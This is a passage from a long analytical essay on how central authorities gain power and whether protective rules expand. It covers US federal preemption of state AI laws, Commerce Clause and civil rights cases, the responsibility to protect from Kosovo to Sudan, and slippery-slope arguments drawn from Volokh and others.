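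Congress almost certainly has the power to make that choice, because selling AI is plainly an economic activity. The executive branch has a weaker legal case when it acts alone. The justices in the pork case refused to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid just because it affects business elsewhere. Withholding money may also conflict with a second part of the 2012 health ruling, which concerned Medicaid, the programme that pays for poor people's health care. Seven justices held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money if they refused to expand the programme. The broadband money matters much less to state budgets, so a state would probably have to rely on other objections, such as the lack of clear permission from Congress.

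The order did not stop the states. The White House's first intervention after it was against a Utah transparency bill that a Republican had presented as a child-safety measure. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*, although Trump's order had promised to exempt child-safety laws from the planned federal override. Illinois adopted a law that GRIP's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) describes as the country's strongest AI safety framework. Colorado did revise its law, Djuric (2026) reported in June in *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US*.

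During 2026, proposals in Congress moved from a federal maximum on AI regulation towards a minimum that states could exceed. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their FRONTIER Act, in July, was still meant to set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December 4, Trahan had revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared her version with the rival SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act and found that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Congress had passed none of them.

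A federal minimum that lets states be stricter can still require a powerful central authority. The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave more to the states, but it would also let the government block a dangerous model.

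### Trade, segregation and the case for central power

Some of the growth in federal power did not require looser reasoning. When most farms and workshops sold to their neighbours, few local decisions affected anyone in another state, but railways changed that. In the early twentieth century Texas kept freight rates low between its own cities, which put merchants just across the border in Shreveport, Louisiana, at a disadvantage. In 1914 the Supreme Court let federal regulators end the discrimination, even though this affected journeys entirely within Texas. A fixed rule about spillovers will cover more activities as communities trade and travel more, and a critic who objects to all of this growth would have to explain who should have helped the Shreveport merchants.

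The strongest defence of central power comes from the history of civil rights. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment promised everyone the equal protection of the laws, and in 1875 Congress banned racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1883 because it thought the amendment restrained only states, not private businesses. Congress therefore relied heavily on its power to regulate interstate commerce when it banned segregation in hotels and restaurants in 1964.

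Two businesses challenged the new law that year. The Heart of Atlanta Motel had 216 rooms, drew about three quarters of its guests from other states and refused to admit Black travellers. Ollie's Barbecue, a family restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, served Black customers only takeaway food. Few of its customers came from out of state, but 46 percent of the roughly $150,000 it spent on food in the previous year went on meat its supplier had bought outside Alabama. The justices unanimously upheld the law in both cases. In the restaurant's case they cited the earlier ruling on Filburn's wheat, reasoning that one segregated restaurant might have little effect on interstate trade but all of them together had a large one.

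The freedom to leave had not ended segregation in the South. About six million Black Americans moved out of the region between 1910 and 1970, yet many southern restaurants refused to seat Black customers until federal law required them to. Anyone who wants to limit a central authority to keeping the peace and protecting the right to leave has to accept that segregation might have lasted much longer under those limits.

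The federal government has also used its power to oppress people. In 1850 Congress required officials and ordinary citizens in free states to help recapture people who had escaped from slavery, and several northern states passed laws to obstruct enforcement. In this case state independence protected liberty, so the civil rights cases are a better argument for particular rules against oppression than for central power in general.

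The men who wrote the Constitution, many of whom owned slaves, would never have agreed to a rule that openly forbade racial exclusion. Such a rule would have been more honest than one that depended on where a restaurant's meat came from, and it would not have given Congress power over wheat. The Fourteenth Amendment later promised equality directly, but about 15 years after its adoption the Supreme Court ruled that it did not apply to private hotels, so the vague Commerce Clause was more useful to Black travellers in 1964.

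## Armed intervention to stop mass atrocities

The US government could make an Alabama restaurant seat Black customers without going to war. But outsiders who want to stop a state from massacring its own people may have to go to war with it, because most states have armies and no government stands above them. The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the approval of the 15-member Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution.

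Since the late 1990s, governments have tried to agree on one narrow exception to state sovereignty, which would allow armed intervention to stop mass atrocities. Even Mill wanted outsiders to leave the Mormons alone only if dissatisfied members were free to go, and people can't get out when their own country's army surrounds them.

### Kosovo

In 1998 Kosovo was a province of Serbia, and about nine in ten of its people were ethnic Albanians. Serbian and Yugoslav forces fighting an Albanian rebel army drove hundreds of thousands of ethnic Albanians from their homes. NATO expected Russia and China to veto any UN Security Council resolution authorising force, so it never asked for one. It began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999. Two days later, Russia asked the Council to demand an end to the bombing, but lost the vote by 12 to three. NATO stopped after 78 days, when President Slobodan Milošević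 agreed to withdraw his troops from Kosovo.

An independent commission initiated by the Swedish government judged in 2000 that NATO's war over Kosovo was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it. The commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. It also found that the bombing protected them poorly at first. During the bombing, Yugoslav forces killed roughly 10,000 Albanians and drove more than 800,000 out of the province. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians.

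The verdict is reasonable for a single case, but it would be dangerous as a general rule because any alliance could call its own war legitimate. The commission recognized this and wanted governments to agree on principles that would bring the law closer to morality.

### What governments kept and cut

In 2000, Canada set up another commission, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), to find such principles. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), argued that a state's sovereignty includes a duty to protect its people, and that this duty passes to other states if the state is unwilling or unable to protect them from serious harm.

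ICISS set six conditions for military force. A proper authority must approve it, and the cause must be large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, under way or imminent. The main purpose must be to stop the suffering. There must be good reason to think that milder measures would fail, the force must be the minimum necessary, and it must have a reasonable chance of doing more good than harm.

The report excluded systematic racial discrimination, the jailing of political opponents and military coups as grounds for armed intervention, leaving them to sanctions and other pressure. It did not say how many deaths count as large-scale. ICISS would ideally have relied on a respected and impartial body outside government to establish the facts. The Red Cross was the obvious candidate, but it refused because taking part in such decisions would endanger its neutral work. ICISS therefore pointed to reports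 by UN agencies and other credible organisations, and to fact-finding missions that the Security Council or the Secretary-General could send.

In September 2005 world leaders endorsed a shorter version in two paragraphs of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005).

| | 2001 report | 2005 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds for force | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
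| Natural disasters | Included if the state won't or can't cope and many may die | Not mentioned |
| Who approves force | The Security Council, with fallbacks if it fails to act | The Security Council, case by case |
| The veto | Permanent members should hold back unless their vital interests are at stake | Not mentioned |
| Conditions on force | Six criteria | Peaceful means are inadequate and the state is "manifestly" failing |

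Governments cut two fallbacks, an emergency session of the General Assembly and action by regional organisations that would seek the Security Council's approval afterwards. Under the 2005 text, as under the 1945 Charter, NATO would therefore still have needed a Council resolution to intervene in Kosovo, and Russia could have vetoed it.

The governments' new list of grounds leaves out storms and famines, but its wording could cover some kinds of repression that ICISS had deliberately excluded. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, crimes against humanity include apartheid, persecution and unlawful imprisonment, if they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. ICISS had wanted force only where such crimes involved mass killing or ethnic cleansing. International lawyers already regarded the bans on genocide and crimes against humanity as peremptory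 norms, which no treaty can override, but the bans do not establish who may enforce them.

### Aid for Myanmar after Cyclone Nargis

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar on May 2, 2008, and killed more than 100,000 people. The military government let in little aid and few foreign relief workers. On May 7 France invoked the responsibility to protect and suggested that the Security Council authorise the delivery of aid. According to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 4* (2008), many UN members saw this as an attempt to extend the responsibility to protect beyond the four crimes to which they had limited it. China said that a natural disaster was not the Council's business. Britain and the United States wanted better access for aid but were wary of acting without the government's consent.

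Brookings' *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect* reports that the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, argued that the case could fall within the list because deliberately denying access caused suffering and death on a scale that could amount to a crime against humanity.

Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who had co-chaired ICISS, warned in *Facing Up to Our Responsibilities* (Evans 2008) that support for the doctrine in poorer countries would "simply evaporate" if governments used it for anything except mass atrocities, and that the old arguments about sovereignty would then return when the next genocide happened. But he also noted that crimes against humanity include "other inhumane acts" that intentionally cause great suffering, and thought there was at least a prima facie case against Myanmar's generals. The text could therefore have covered Myanmar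 without amendment.

Edward Luck, the UN's special adviser on the doctrine, rejected this reading. In *International Disaster Assistance* (Luck, 2008), he told American senators that a crime against humanity would require something like murder or extermination as part of an attack on civilians. He thought obstructing aid could be morally repugnant without being one of the four crimes. The Secretary-General took the same position in *Implementing the responsibility to protect* (United Nations, 2009), writing that extending the concept to disasters, climate change or HIV/AIDS would stretch it "beyond recognition or operational utility".

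The generals gradually admitted more aid after the Secretary-General and neighbouring countries negotiated with them. By mid-June, Luck said, international agencies and the Red Cross had reached an estimated 1.3 million of the 2.4 million people affected. He doubted that a military confrontation would have saved lives, and relief agencies had warned that airdropping supplies with nobody on the ground to distribute them would be inefficient and possibly dangerous. Still, more than a million people had waited over a month for help, and they bore some of the harm of keeping the list narrow.

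### The vote on Libya

Protests against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya became an armed revolt in February 2011. The Security Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo and other sanctions on February 26, but Gaddafi's forces then retook several towns and approached Benghazi, the rebels' main city. He promised to show his enemies "no mercy".

On March 17 the Council passed resolution 1973 with ten votes in favour, one more than it needed, and none against. The resolution set up a no-fly zone and let states take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but banned any foreign occupation force. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) records why Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. Russia complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what its limits would be. India said the Council had little clear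 information and had not yet received a report from the Secretary-General's envoy. Brazil feared that force might do more harm than good to the civilians it was supposed to protect. China had similar doubts but did not use its veto, because the Arab League and the African Union wanted action.

Western aircraft stopped the advance on Benghazi within days. NATO then kept bombing for seven months while the rebels captured the rest of the country. On October 20 NATO aircraft struck a convoy carrying Gaddafi out of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

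### Whether NATO exceeded its mandate

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then an adviser at the French foreign ministry, defends the intervention in *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016). He argues that the authority to protect civilians was separate from the no-fly zone and broader than it. In his view, the resolution did not rule out special forces, because a few soldiers who govern nothing are not an occupation force, and diplomats know that "all necessary measures" means war. He also argues that weakening Gaddafi's regime was a way of protecting civilians, since Gaddafi was the main danger to them and refused to negotiate his departure. He concedes that the strike on the fleeing convoy was arguably unnecessary.

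He also argues that Russia cannot have been surprised, because most Council members had openly said that Gaddafi should go. This is less convincing, because the resolution did not make his removal a goal, and a state that abstains on a resolution has not accepted the speeches of those who voted for it.

The British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention in Libya had turned into an "opportunist policy of regime change", according to Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*. The government rejected the criticism. Lord Richards, the head of Britain's armed forces during the war, had told the committee in *Examination of intervention and collapse and the UK's future policy options* that one aim "morphed almost ineluctably into the other", because protecting civilians almost certainly meant confronting Gaddafi.

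If Richards was right, the problem goes beyond Libya. A government that massacres its people is usually the main danger to them, so permission to protect the people can nearly always become permission to remove the government. ICISS had said that overthrowing a regime is not in itself a legitimate aim, but that disabling its capacity to harm its people may be essential. It is hard to disable that capacity from the air without also overthrowing the regime.

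### Lives saved or lost

The American political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the intervention led to far more deaths than it prevented. In the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013), he estimates that about 1,000 people had died by mid-March, when Gaddafi was close to winning. NATO's help let the rebels fight for another seven months, and at least 7,000 more people died. After the war, rebels carried out scores of reprisal killings and expelled 30,000 mostly Black residents from the town of Tawergha. Other estimates vary widely. The rebels first estimated 30,000 dead. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, thinks the most accurate count is probably from a 2013 Libyan government study, which found 4,700 dead on the rebel side and at least 2,100 missing but did not include Gaddafi's losses.

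Nobody can know how many people would have died if NATO had stayed out of Libya. Kuperman thinks the number would have been small, because Gaddafi had not massacred civilians in the towns he had already recaptured. In Misrata, a city of 400,000, the first seven weeks of fighting killed 257 people, and only 30 of the 949 wounded were women or children.

For the intervention to have saved as many people as Kuperman says died because of it, Gaddafi's forces would have had to kill about 7,000 of Benghazi's roughly 700,000 people. That one percent death rate is more than 15 times the rate in Misrata. But NATO was bombing Gaddafi's troops for the last three of Misrata's seven weeks, so Misrata's death rate does not show what an unopposed army would have done. Gaddafi might also have taken Benghazi and then faced a long insurgency, as the government did in Syria. The National's *The imperfect nature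 of the UK's Libya report* criticised the British committee for underestimating the threat he posed.

Kuperman also thinks the prospect of rescue can cause violence, because rebels who could not win alone may provoke a government into atrocities in the hope that foreigners will intervene. He believes the intervention in Libya encouraged Syria's protesters to take up arms in mid-2011. That is hard to test, since Syrian soldiers had been shooting protesters for months, which could by itself explain why they took up arms.

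### Brazil's proposal

In November 2011 Brazil circulated a proposal called "responsibility while protecting" at the UN. Brazil accepted the 2005 text but wanted stricter rules for carrying it out. Under the proposal, states should exhaust peaceful means first and analyse the likely consequences of force case by case. Each mandate should have legal, operational and time limits, force should never cause more harm than it was meant to prevent, and the Council should monitor how states interpret its resolutions.

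Western governments objected that a fixed sequence of steps could delay a rescue until it was too late. Brazil softened this requirement in 2012 and soon stopped promoting the proposal, which the Council never adopted.

The lack of a time limit in Resolution 1973 deserved more attention. Without one, NATO members on the Security Council could have vetoed any attempt to end the mandate while the war continued. If the resolution had expired after 90 days, its supporters would have needed a new vote in June, and Russia or China could have stopped the bombing by vetoing the renewal. That would have given the interveners a strong reason to keep to the agreed terms. But Gaddafi might also have known how long he had to hold out.

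### From Syria to Sudan

In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning Syria's government, and Russia cited Libya as a reason. Jeangène Vilmer regards this as a convenient excuse, because Russia had strategic interests in Syria but none in Libya. Russia later vetoed more than a dozen other drafts on Syria. The UN estimated that the war killed over 300,000 civilians in its first ten years.

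The Council also failed to act when Myanmar's army drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh in 2017. Between October 2023 and September 2025 the United States vetoed six drafts calling for a ceasefire or a humanitarian pause in Gaza. A UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide there, which Israel denies.

In Sudan, the army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been at war since April 2023. The UN Security Council told the RSF in June 2024 to stop besieging the city of El Fasher. That November, Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting civilians that the other 14 members supported. The RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025 and massacred so many people that the blood was visible in satellite photographs. Gavin (2026) notes in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)* that the massacre had been widely expected.

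Warnings resumed in June 2026, when RSF troops gathered around another city, El Obeid. The UN Security Council warned of an "imminent risk of mass atrocities" and demanded that the RSF halt (Global Issues, *Security Council warns of mass atrocity risk in El Obeid*, 2026). On July 3 the UN Human Rights Council, a separate body that cannot authorise force, held an emergency session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Human Rights Council Holds Landmark Session to Prevent Atrocities* (2026) welcomed the session for taking place before the feared killings rather than after them. The session led to an urgent inquiry (The Irish Times, 2026).

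In late August the Security Council was still discussing whether to extend its Darfur arms embargo to the rest of Sudan (Abdelaziz, *UN Security Council and Sudan*, 2026). Campaigners wanted an international force to protect civilians. *Protecting Civilians In Sudan*, by Andemariam, Khair and Delbaere, lists the reasons governments give for not sending one, including vetoes, cost and the lack of Sudan's consent. By early October large-scale fighting had also resumed in northern Ethiopia, where civilian casualties were rising, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Atrocity Alert No. 497* (2026).

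### Expansion, pretext and inaction

A rule against atrocities can fail because its list of grounds for intervention grows, because states use it as a pretext, or because nobody enforces it. At the UN the list has hardly grown, and France's attempt to extend it in 2008 made other governments guard it more closely. Regional bodies have gone further. The African Union's founding charter let it intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In 2003 its leaders adopted an amendment adding serious threats to "legitimate order", but for two decades too few members ratified it for it to take effect. In 2017 West African troops entered the Gambia to make a president who had lost an election step down. The winner had asked for help, and the loser left without a battle. The Gambia is tiny and almost surrounded by Senegal, so intervening there took little effort.

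Russia offers the clearest examples of pretext. When it invaded Georgia in 2008, its officials accused Georgia of genocide in the breakaway region of South Ossetia and spoke of a responsibility to protect. Georgian shelling had started the war, but Russia claimed 2,000 people had died, and its own investigators later counted 162 civilian deaths. President Vladimir Putin again alleged genocide when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. The International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence for the allegation and ordered Russia to stop, but Russia ignored the order. The Security Council approved neither invasion, so the 2005 text gave Russia no legal justification. Russia might well have invaded without claiming to protect anyone.

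Inaction has been by far the most common failure. The Council has very rarely authorised force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government, and Libya was the first clear case. But outsiders can fail to stop a massacre without breaching the doctrine. ICISS accepted that outsiders cannot rescue some people without starting a larger war, and that this would in practice rule out force against any permanent member of the Council. This does not excuse the weak response in Sudan, where the Council had milder measures available and was slow to use them.

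A central authority far stronger than the UN would remove many of the causes of inaction. It would not need countries to volunteer troops, and no community could threaten it with a major war. If it intervened reliably, rulers might not begin massacres. But the risk Kuperman worries about would also grow, because rebels could rely on intervention too.

The UN's short list is poor evidence that a stronger authority would keep its own list short. Some of the governments that defended the list in 2008 feared becoming targets, and they had votes or vetoes. An authority that did not need their consent could have landed aid in Myanmar against the generals' wishes, and might have been right to do so. That would have set a precedent for intervening in the next famine or epidemic.

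Cheap force also makes weak warnings more persuasive. Suppose that a warning of mass killing has a probability *g* of being true, that *A* people would die if nobody acted, and that intervention would save a share *s* of them but kill *K* others. It saves lives on average if

g × s × A > K.

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed about 800,000 people. If an intervention would save half of them but cause 7,000 deaths, the toll Kuperman attributes to the intervention in Libya, the inequality holds whenever *g* is above 1.75 percent. Anyone who could make another Rwanda seem even slightly possible could then justify a war. ICISS set a stricter standard by asking for clear evidence that large-scale killing was likely. The authority should keep that standard even though it will sometimes mean acting too late, and an independent body should decide whether the evidence meets it.

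Mandates that expire unless a broad majority of communities renews them would address the mission drift seen in Libya. But they would restrain the authority only if its soldiers obeyed the vote. The UN has never had this problem because it has no army of its own. If the authority itself began killing people, communities could resist only with forces they had kept, and a community strong enough to resist the authority could also block a rescue.

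## How one protection leads to another

Since 2005, governments have barely changed the list of crimes that can justify an armed rescue. American judges, by contrast, let federal power grow enormously between 1937 and 1942, then mostly stopped allowing it to expand. The other cases vary just as much.

| Case | Who is harmed | Can they leave? | Evidence that triggers action | Enforcement needed | What happened to the rule |
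| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polygamy | Plural wives, girls who marry young, young men whom elders expel | Adults can, often at great cost | In Canada, a reasoned fear of harm; for serious charges in Utah, abuse or coercion | Police and prosecutors | Held in Canada, shrank in Utah |
| Closed communities | Children | Rarely before they grow up | Danger to a particular child, or missing vaccinations or lessons | Home visits, fines, removal | Grew for vaccines, shrank for lessons |
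| Farming and slaughter | Livestock | Never | Scientific findings about suffering | Inspecting farms and slaughterhouses, or refusing their products | Grew in two Belgian regions and California |
| Digital minds | Programs that may be able to suffer | Only if someone runs them elsewhere | No accepted test | Searching private computers | No protective rule yet |
| Consent to bondage or injury | The person who agrees, and her later self | Often not, if the change is permanent | Serious injury, or signs of pressure | Refusing to enforce contracts, licensing or closing clinics | Mostly held in England |
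| Persuasion | Converts, donors and their families | Usually, unless the recruiter controls their job or home | Rank, a hidden identity, large losses | Lawsuits, disclosure rules, dissolution | Narrowed in Greece, grew in Japan |
| Dangerous technology | Possibly everyone | There is nowhere to go | A forecast, before any harm | Inspecting laboratories and suppliers | Nuclear inspectors gained powers but kept to one subject |
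| Spillovers between states | People in other states | Moving may not help | Many small effects added together | Federal agents, courts and money | Grew until 1942, then mostly levelled off |
| Mass atrocities | Civilians under attack, often by their own government | Often not | Reports of large-scale killing | Armies | The list held, and armed rescue stayed rare |

Each case is in the table because somebody was pressing for a rule, so we can't use the last column to estimate how often rules grow in general. Still, the column is hard to reconcile with steady movement in one direction.

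A more severe harm does not necessarily require a more intrusive search to find. Satellites can photograph a massacre, so nobody has to search homes to discover one, though stopping it may take an army. To find a program in torment, officials might have to search the computers of people who have done nothing wrong. If a wife in a polygamous household feels safe calling the police, officials can skip most inspections of her home. Intrusive powers are largely a substitute for complaints, and the demand for them is greatest where victims can neither speak nor leave.

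### What makes a slope slippery

In a 1985 article, the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer named the two ends of a slippery slope. The "instant case" is the acceptable decision under discussion, and the "danger case" is the bad decision it may lead to. *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* (Mayo, 1992) explains that Schauer wanted to distinguish slope arguments from several similar ones. For example, objecting that a court has no authority to decide a question is different from predicting that it will decide the next one badly.

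Mayo doubts that the two objections are separate. He imagines a mother at a checkout who lets her small child choose a candy bar. The bar does no harm, but the child may conclude that he has a say in the shopping. A thin framework has the same problem. Communities that let a central authority require one vaccine have also conceded its right to make decisions about their children's bodies.

The fullest account of how slopes work is *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) by Eugene Volokh, an American law professor. He counts as a slippery slope any situation in which decision A, which you may like, makes it materially more likely that other people will adopt B, which you oppose. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, use the term "automaton objection" for the argument that if B is bad, we can just refuse it when the time comes. Volokh's answer is that the people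 who vote on B may not share your view of it, so you may see a clear line between the two decisions and still lose the vote on where to draw it.

### When the inspectors are already there

Suppose an inspection system costs 100 to build and 10 to extend to a second task. Rule A, perhaps against child abuse, is worth 120 to the communities as a whole, so they build the system and gain a net 20. Rule B, perhaps against an unpopular ritual, is worth only 30 and would need the same inspectors.

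B without A: 30 − 100 = −70

B after A: 30 − 10 = 20

B fails alone but passes once A exists, even though nobody has changed her mind about the ritual. If a member gains 20 from A but would lose 50 from B, and B is certain to follow, supporting A leaves her 30 worse off, so she has reason to oppose a rule she likes. If she thinks B will follow with probability *p*, she should oppose A when 50*p* is greater than 20, which is when *p* is above 40 percent.

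Volokh works out a similar example with votes. A town is considering street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want none, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 percent want cameras with both. But 30 percent of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. The full system would therefore get only 42 percent at first, while plain cameras get 56 percent and pass. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears and face recognition passes with 60 percent, so the moderates who voted for plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

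One rule can also remove a legal obstacle to enforcing another. American police cannot legally search every house for guns, but Volokh thinks a register of owners could give them grounds to search particular homes if legislators later banned the guns. He notes that England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after registering them, but says nobody can be sure the registers helped cause this.

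Evasion is another way one rule leads to the next. Volokh once wrote a newspaper article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with floppy hats and large sunglasses, and that the town would then be under pressure to fine the car's owner no matter who was driving. He didn't mind that result, but he admitted he hadn't foreseen it. Alexander's compulsory class has the same weakness, since parents who keep a child at home give supporters of the class a reason to back inspections they would have rejected at the outset.

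### Attitudes, small steps and precedents

Some laws change what people think. A voter who knows little about a drug may reasonably take its illegality as evidence that it is dangerous. In a survey that Volokh cites, support for racial preferences in federal contracts rose from 43 to 57 percent when interviewers said Congress had already enacted them. He expects the effect to be strongest on complicated subjects where people have no firm opinion. If he is right, an early law on digital minds could shape opinion much more than another law on polygamy would.

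Judges can respond in the same way. When the Strasbourg court upheld the Belgian slaughter rules, it treated similar laws in other countries as evidence that moral views had changed. Each parliament that passes such a law therefore makes the next one easier to defend, whether or not its members had learned anything new about the animals.

Small changes may pass because few people have time to fight them. Volokh gives the example of a ban on a rare type of rifle that nobody you know owns. Reporters would rather cover the first step than the seventh, and anyone who campaigns hard against a minor rule risks looking like a fanatic. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that restricting cigarette machines did not put the town on a slippery slope to a total ban on smoking in public places. The official's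 commission later banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. Concept creep suggests that a rule can even expand without a second vote.

*Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that when one decision leads to another, it is usually because the justification for the first would also support the second. The French ruling on human dignity, which arose from a nightclub stunt and later helped to stop a comedian's show, fits this pattern. But precedents can also reduce central power. The *Yoder* ruling on Amish schooling, for example, now helps parents of many faiths resist public-school lessons.

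### Momentum and its opposite

Political victories affect later votes because legislators, who don't know how strong a movement is, judge it by whether it has just won. When the US House of Representatives passed a gun-control bill in 1991, Charles Schumer, who supported it, said that the gun lobby had lost its "aura of invincibility". Volokh thinks this gives opponents of B a reason to fight even a harmless A if its supporters also want B. That would make agreement on a thin framework very difficult, since most proposals come from people who also want something else.

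Winning can also weaken a movement. After the United States banned alcohol in 1920, donations to anti-alcohol groups fell sharply, partly because supporters thought they had won. In *Sticky Slopes*, Schraub (2013) gives that name to victories that block a movement's later goals. The responsibility to protect may be an example, since its adoption made many governments warier when France tried to apply it to a cyclone.

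Changes in American gun law after Volokh's article are a useful test of his argument, because guns were his main example. The federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on handguns in Washington, D.C., and held that individuals have a constitutional right to own them. Several states passed stricter laws in the same years. The mechanisms he described may all have operated, but at the national level stronger forces pushed the other way.

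### Do protections steadily erode freedom?

Even when a stricter rule follows a mild one, the mild rule may not be the cause. A post on The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, argues that the same motives usually produce both. A requirement to buy health insurance would not cause a requirement to buy broccoli. If Congress passed both, some common aim would explain them, and either could have come first. The post also quotes Schauer's warning that many slippery-slope claims are exaggerations and that people who make them should supply evidence.

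This objection explains a good deal. Railways and national markets would have enlarged federal power under almost any reading of the Constitution, and Volokh himself thinks a strong federal government was probably inevitable. He had wanted to include historical case studies but could seldom show what would have happened without the first step. But the objection fails in the inspection example because the order matters there. Rule B could never have come first, since it was not worth 100 to anyone.

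Other slippery slopes have stopped partway. Mayo discusses the worry that a court that accepts a jury of six may go on to accept a smaller one. The US Supreme Court accepted six jurors in 1970 but rejected five in 1978. Volokh mentions the rise in the top US income tax rate, from 2 percent in the 1890s to 91 percent in the 1950s, as a possible slope, but Congress later cut the rate to 37 percent.

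Such examples are weaker evidence than they look. Rizzo and Whitman point out that people who believe a warning may act on it and so prevent the slide. The list of atrocities may have stayed short because diplomats feared it would grow. If so, the record shows that vigilance can work, so it does not prove that vigilance is unnecessary.

But too much vigilance is also harmful. A framework whose members rejected every rule for fear of the next would have no rule against selling children. In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, Enoch (2001) applies slope reasoning to slope arguments themselves. These arguments depend on people being bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, people will also be bad at distinguishing sound slope arguments from unsound ones, and by the same logic they should stop using them.

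Several of the protections also increased people's freedom, whereas the idea of erosion assumes that each new rule reduces it. The federal ban on segregation took a liberty away from restaurant owners and gave a much larger one to Black travellers. The English presumption of undue influence encourages religious communities to let their members talk to outsiders. A rule that voids slavery contracts removes one option from the person who signs and preserves nearly all the others. In a framework that relies on people being free to leave their communities, rules like these help ensure that they can.

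### Error, ambition and learning

Volokh observes that what one person sees as learning, another sees as desensitisation. In 1999 Vermont's highest court ruled that same-sex couples must receive the benefits of marriage. It relied partly on earlier state laws that let such couples adopt children and protected gay people from discrimination. An opponent could say that those modest laws led to what he had feared. A supporter could agree, and add that they had made it harder to ignore families who already existed.

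A slippery-slope prediction can be correct and still be a bad reason to refuse the first step. An American slaveholder who warned in 1860 that abolition would lead to Black men voting would have been right within ten years. A related difficulty, which Rizzo and Whitman call the presentism objection, is explaining why today's opinion of a later step should count for more than the opinion of the people who will have to decide on it.

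One way to tell learning from mere growth is to ask whether the harm would exist without the earlier rule. Congress banned racial discrimination by employers in 1964, age discrimination in 1967 and disability discrimination in 1990. Volokh finds it hard to imagine the later bans without the first. But employers had turned away disabled workers long before 1964, so the 1990 law dealt with victims whom Congress had neglected. By contrast, the government had largely created the problem of Roscoe Filburn's home-grown wheat. When a second rule mostly repairs the effects of the first, its supporters have learned little about any victim, and repealing the first rule might work just as well.

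The Texas raid showed that a real victim doesn't justify every response. Judges there could correct the officials' mistake by asking for proof about each family. A mistake about digital minds would be harder to correct, because neither the suspected victims nor their owners could settle whether the programs felt anything.

Ambition is harder to establish because it requires evidence of motive. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* blames Franklin Roosevelt for using the Great Depression as a pretext to override the limits on federal power. But Congress passed his programmes and voters re-elected him three times, which could also be expected if people thought the old limits had failed them. Asking who gains from a rule's wording is more useful. For example, UniGov's class supports children's right to leave, but UniGov itself gains from putting its own capital first on the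 list.

Volokh suggests that someone who dislikes B might still accept A if she has some reason to doubt her judgment of B and expects that whatever persuades her neighbours would persuade her too. A framework's founders could reasonably be in that position about animals or digital minds. If they lock in their rules to keep people from expanding them out of ambition, they also prevent the rules from expanding as people learn more.

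### Counting rules

If 100 communities live under ten prohibitions, each forbidding something that only one community wants to do, at most ten communities have to change their behaviour. If a single power to enter any home without notice replaced those prohibitions, the list would be nine items shorter, but all 100 communities would live differently, including those that never break a rule.

Adding a rule can make a framework thinner if the rule limits what officials may do. The strict test that Texas applies after an emergency removal is one example. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of thinness, since a constitution with a single rule forbidding all harm could give officials much more power.

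Even a single rule, the right to leave, takes a great deal of power to enforce. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, exit rights can hold against every community only if some enforcer can override every community, and nobody can exit from that enforcer. The post adds that people will dispute where preventing domination ends and imposing values begins.

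A better measure would start with what people can no longer do and how much it mattered to them. It would include the burden on the innocent, such as how many blameless households officials search for each offender they find. It should also include the cost of adding another rule. In the inspection example, the communities have only one rule after they adopt A, but a second would now cost 10 instead of 100. These quantities don't add up to a single score, because a sect that prays in secret and a village that raises pigs will weigh them differently. But they would show changes that we would miss by only counting rules. For example, a network of cameras worn around every neck would thicken a framework as soon as it was built, even if officials left it switched off and added no rules.

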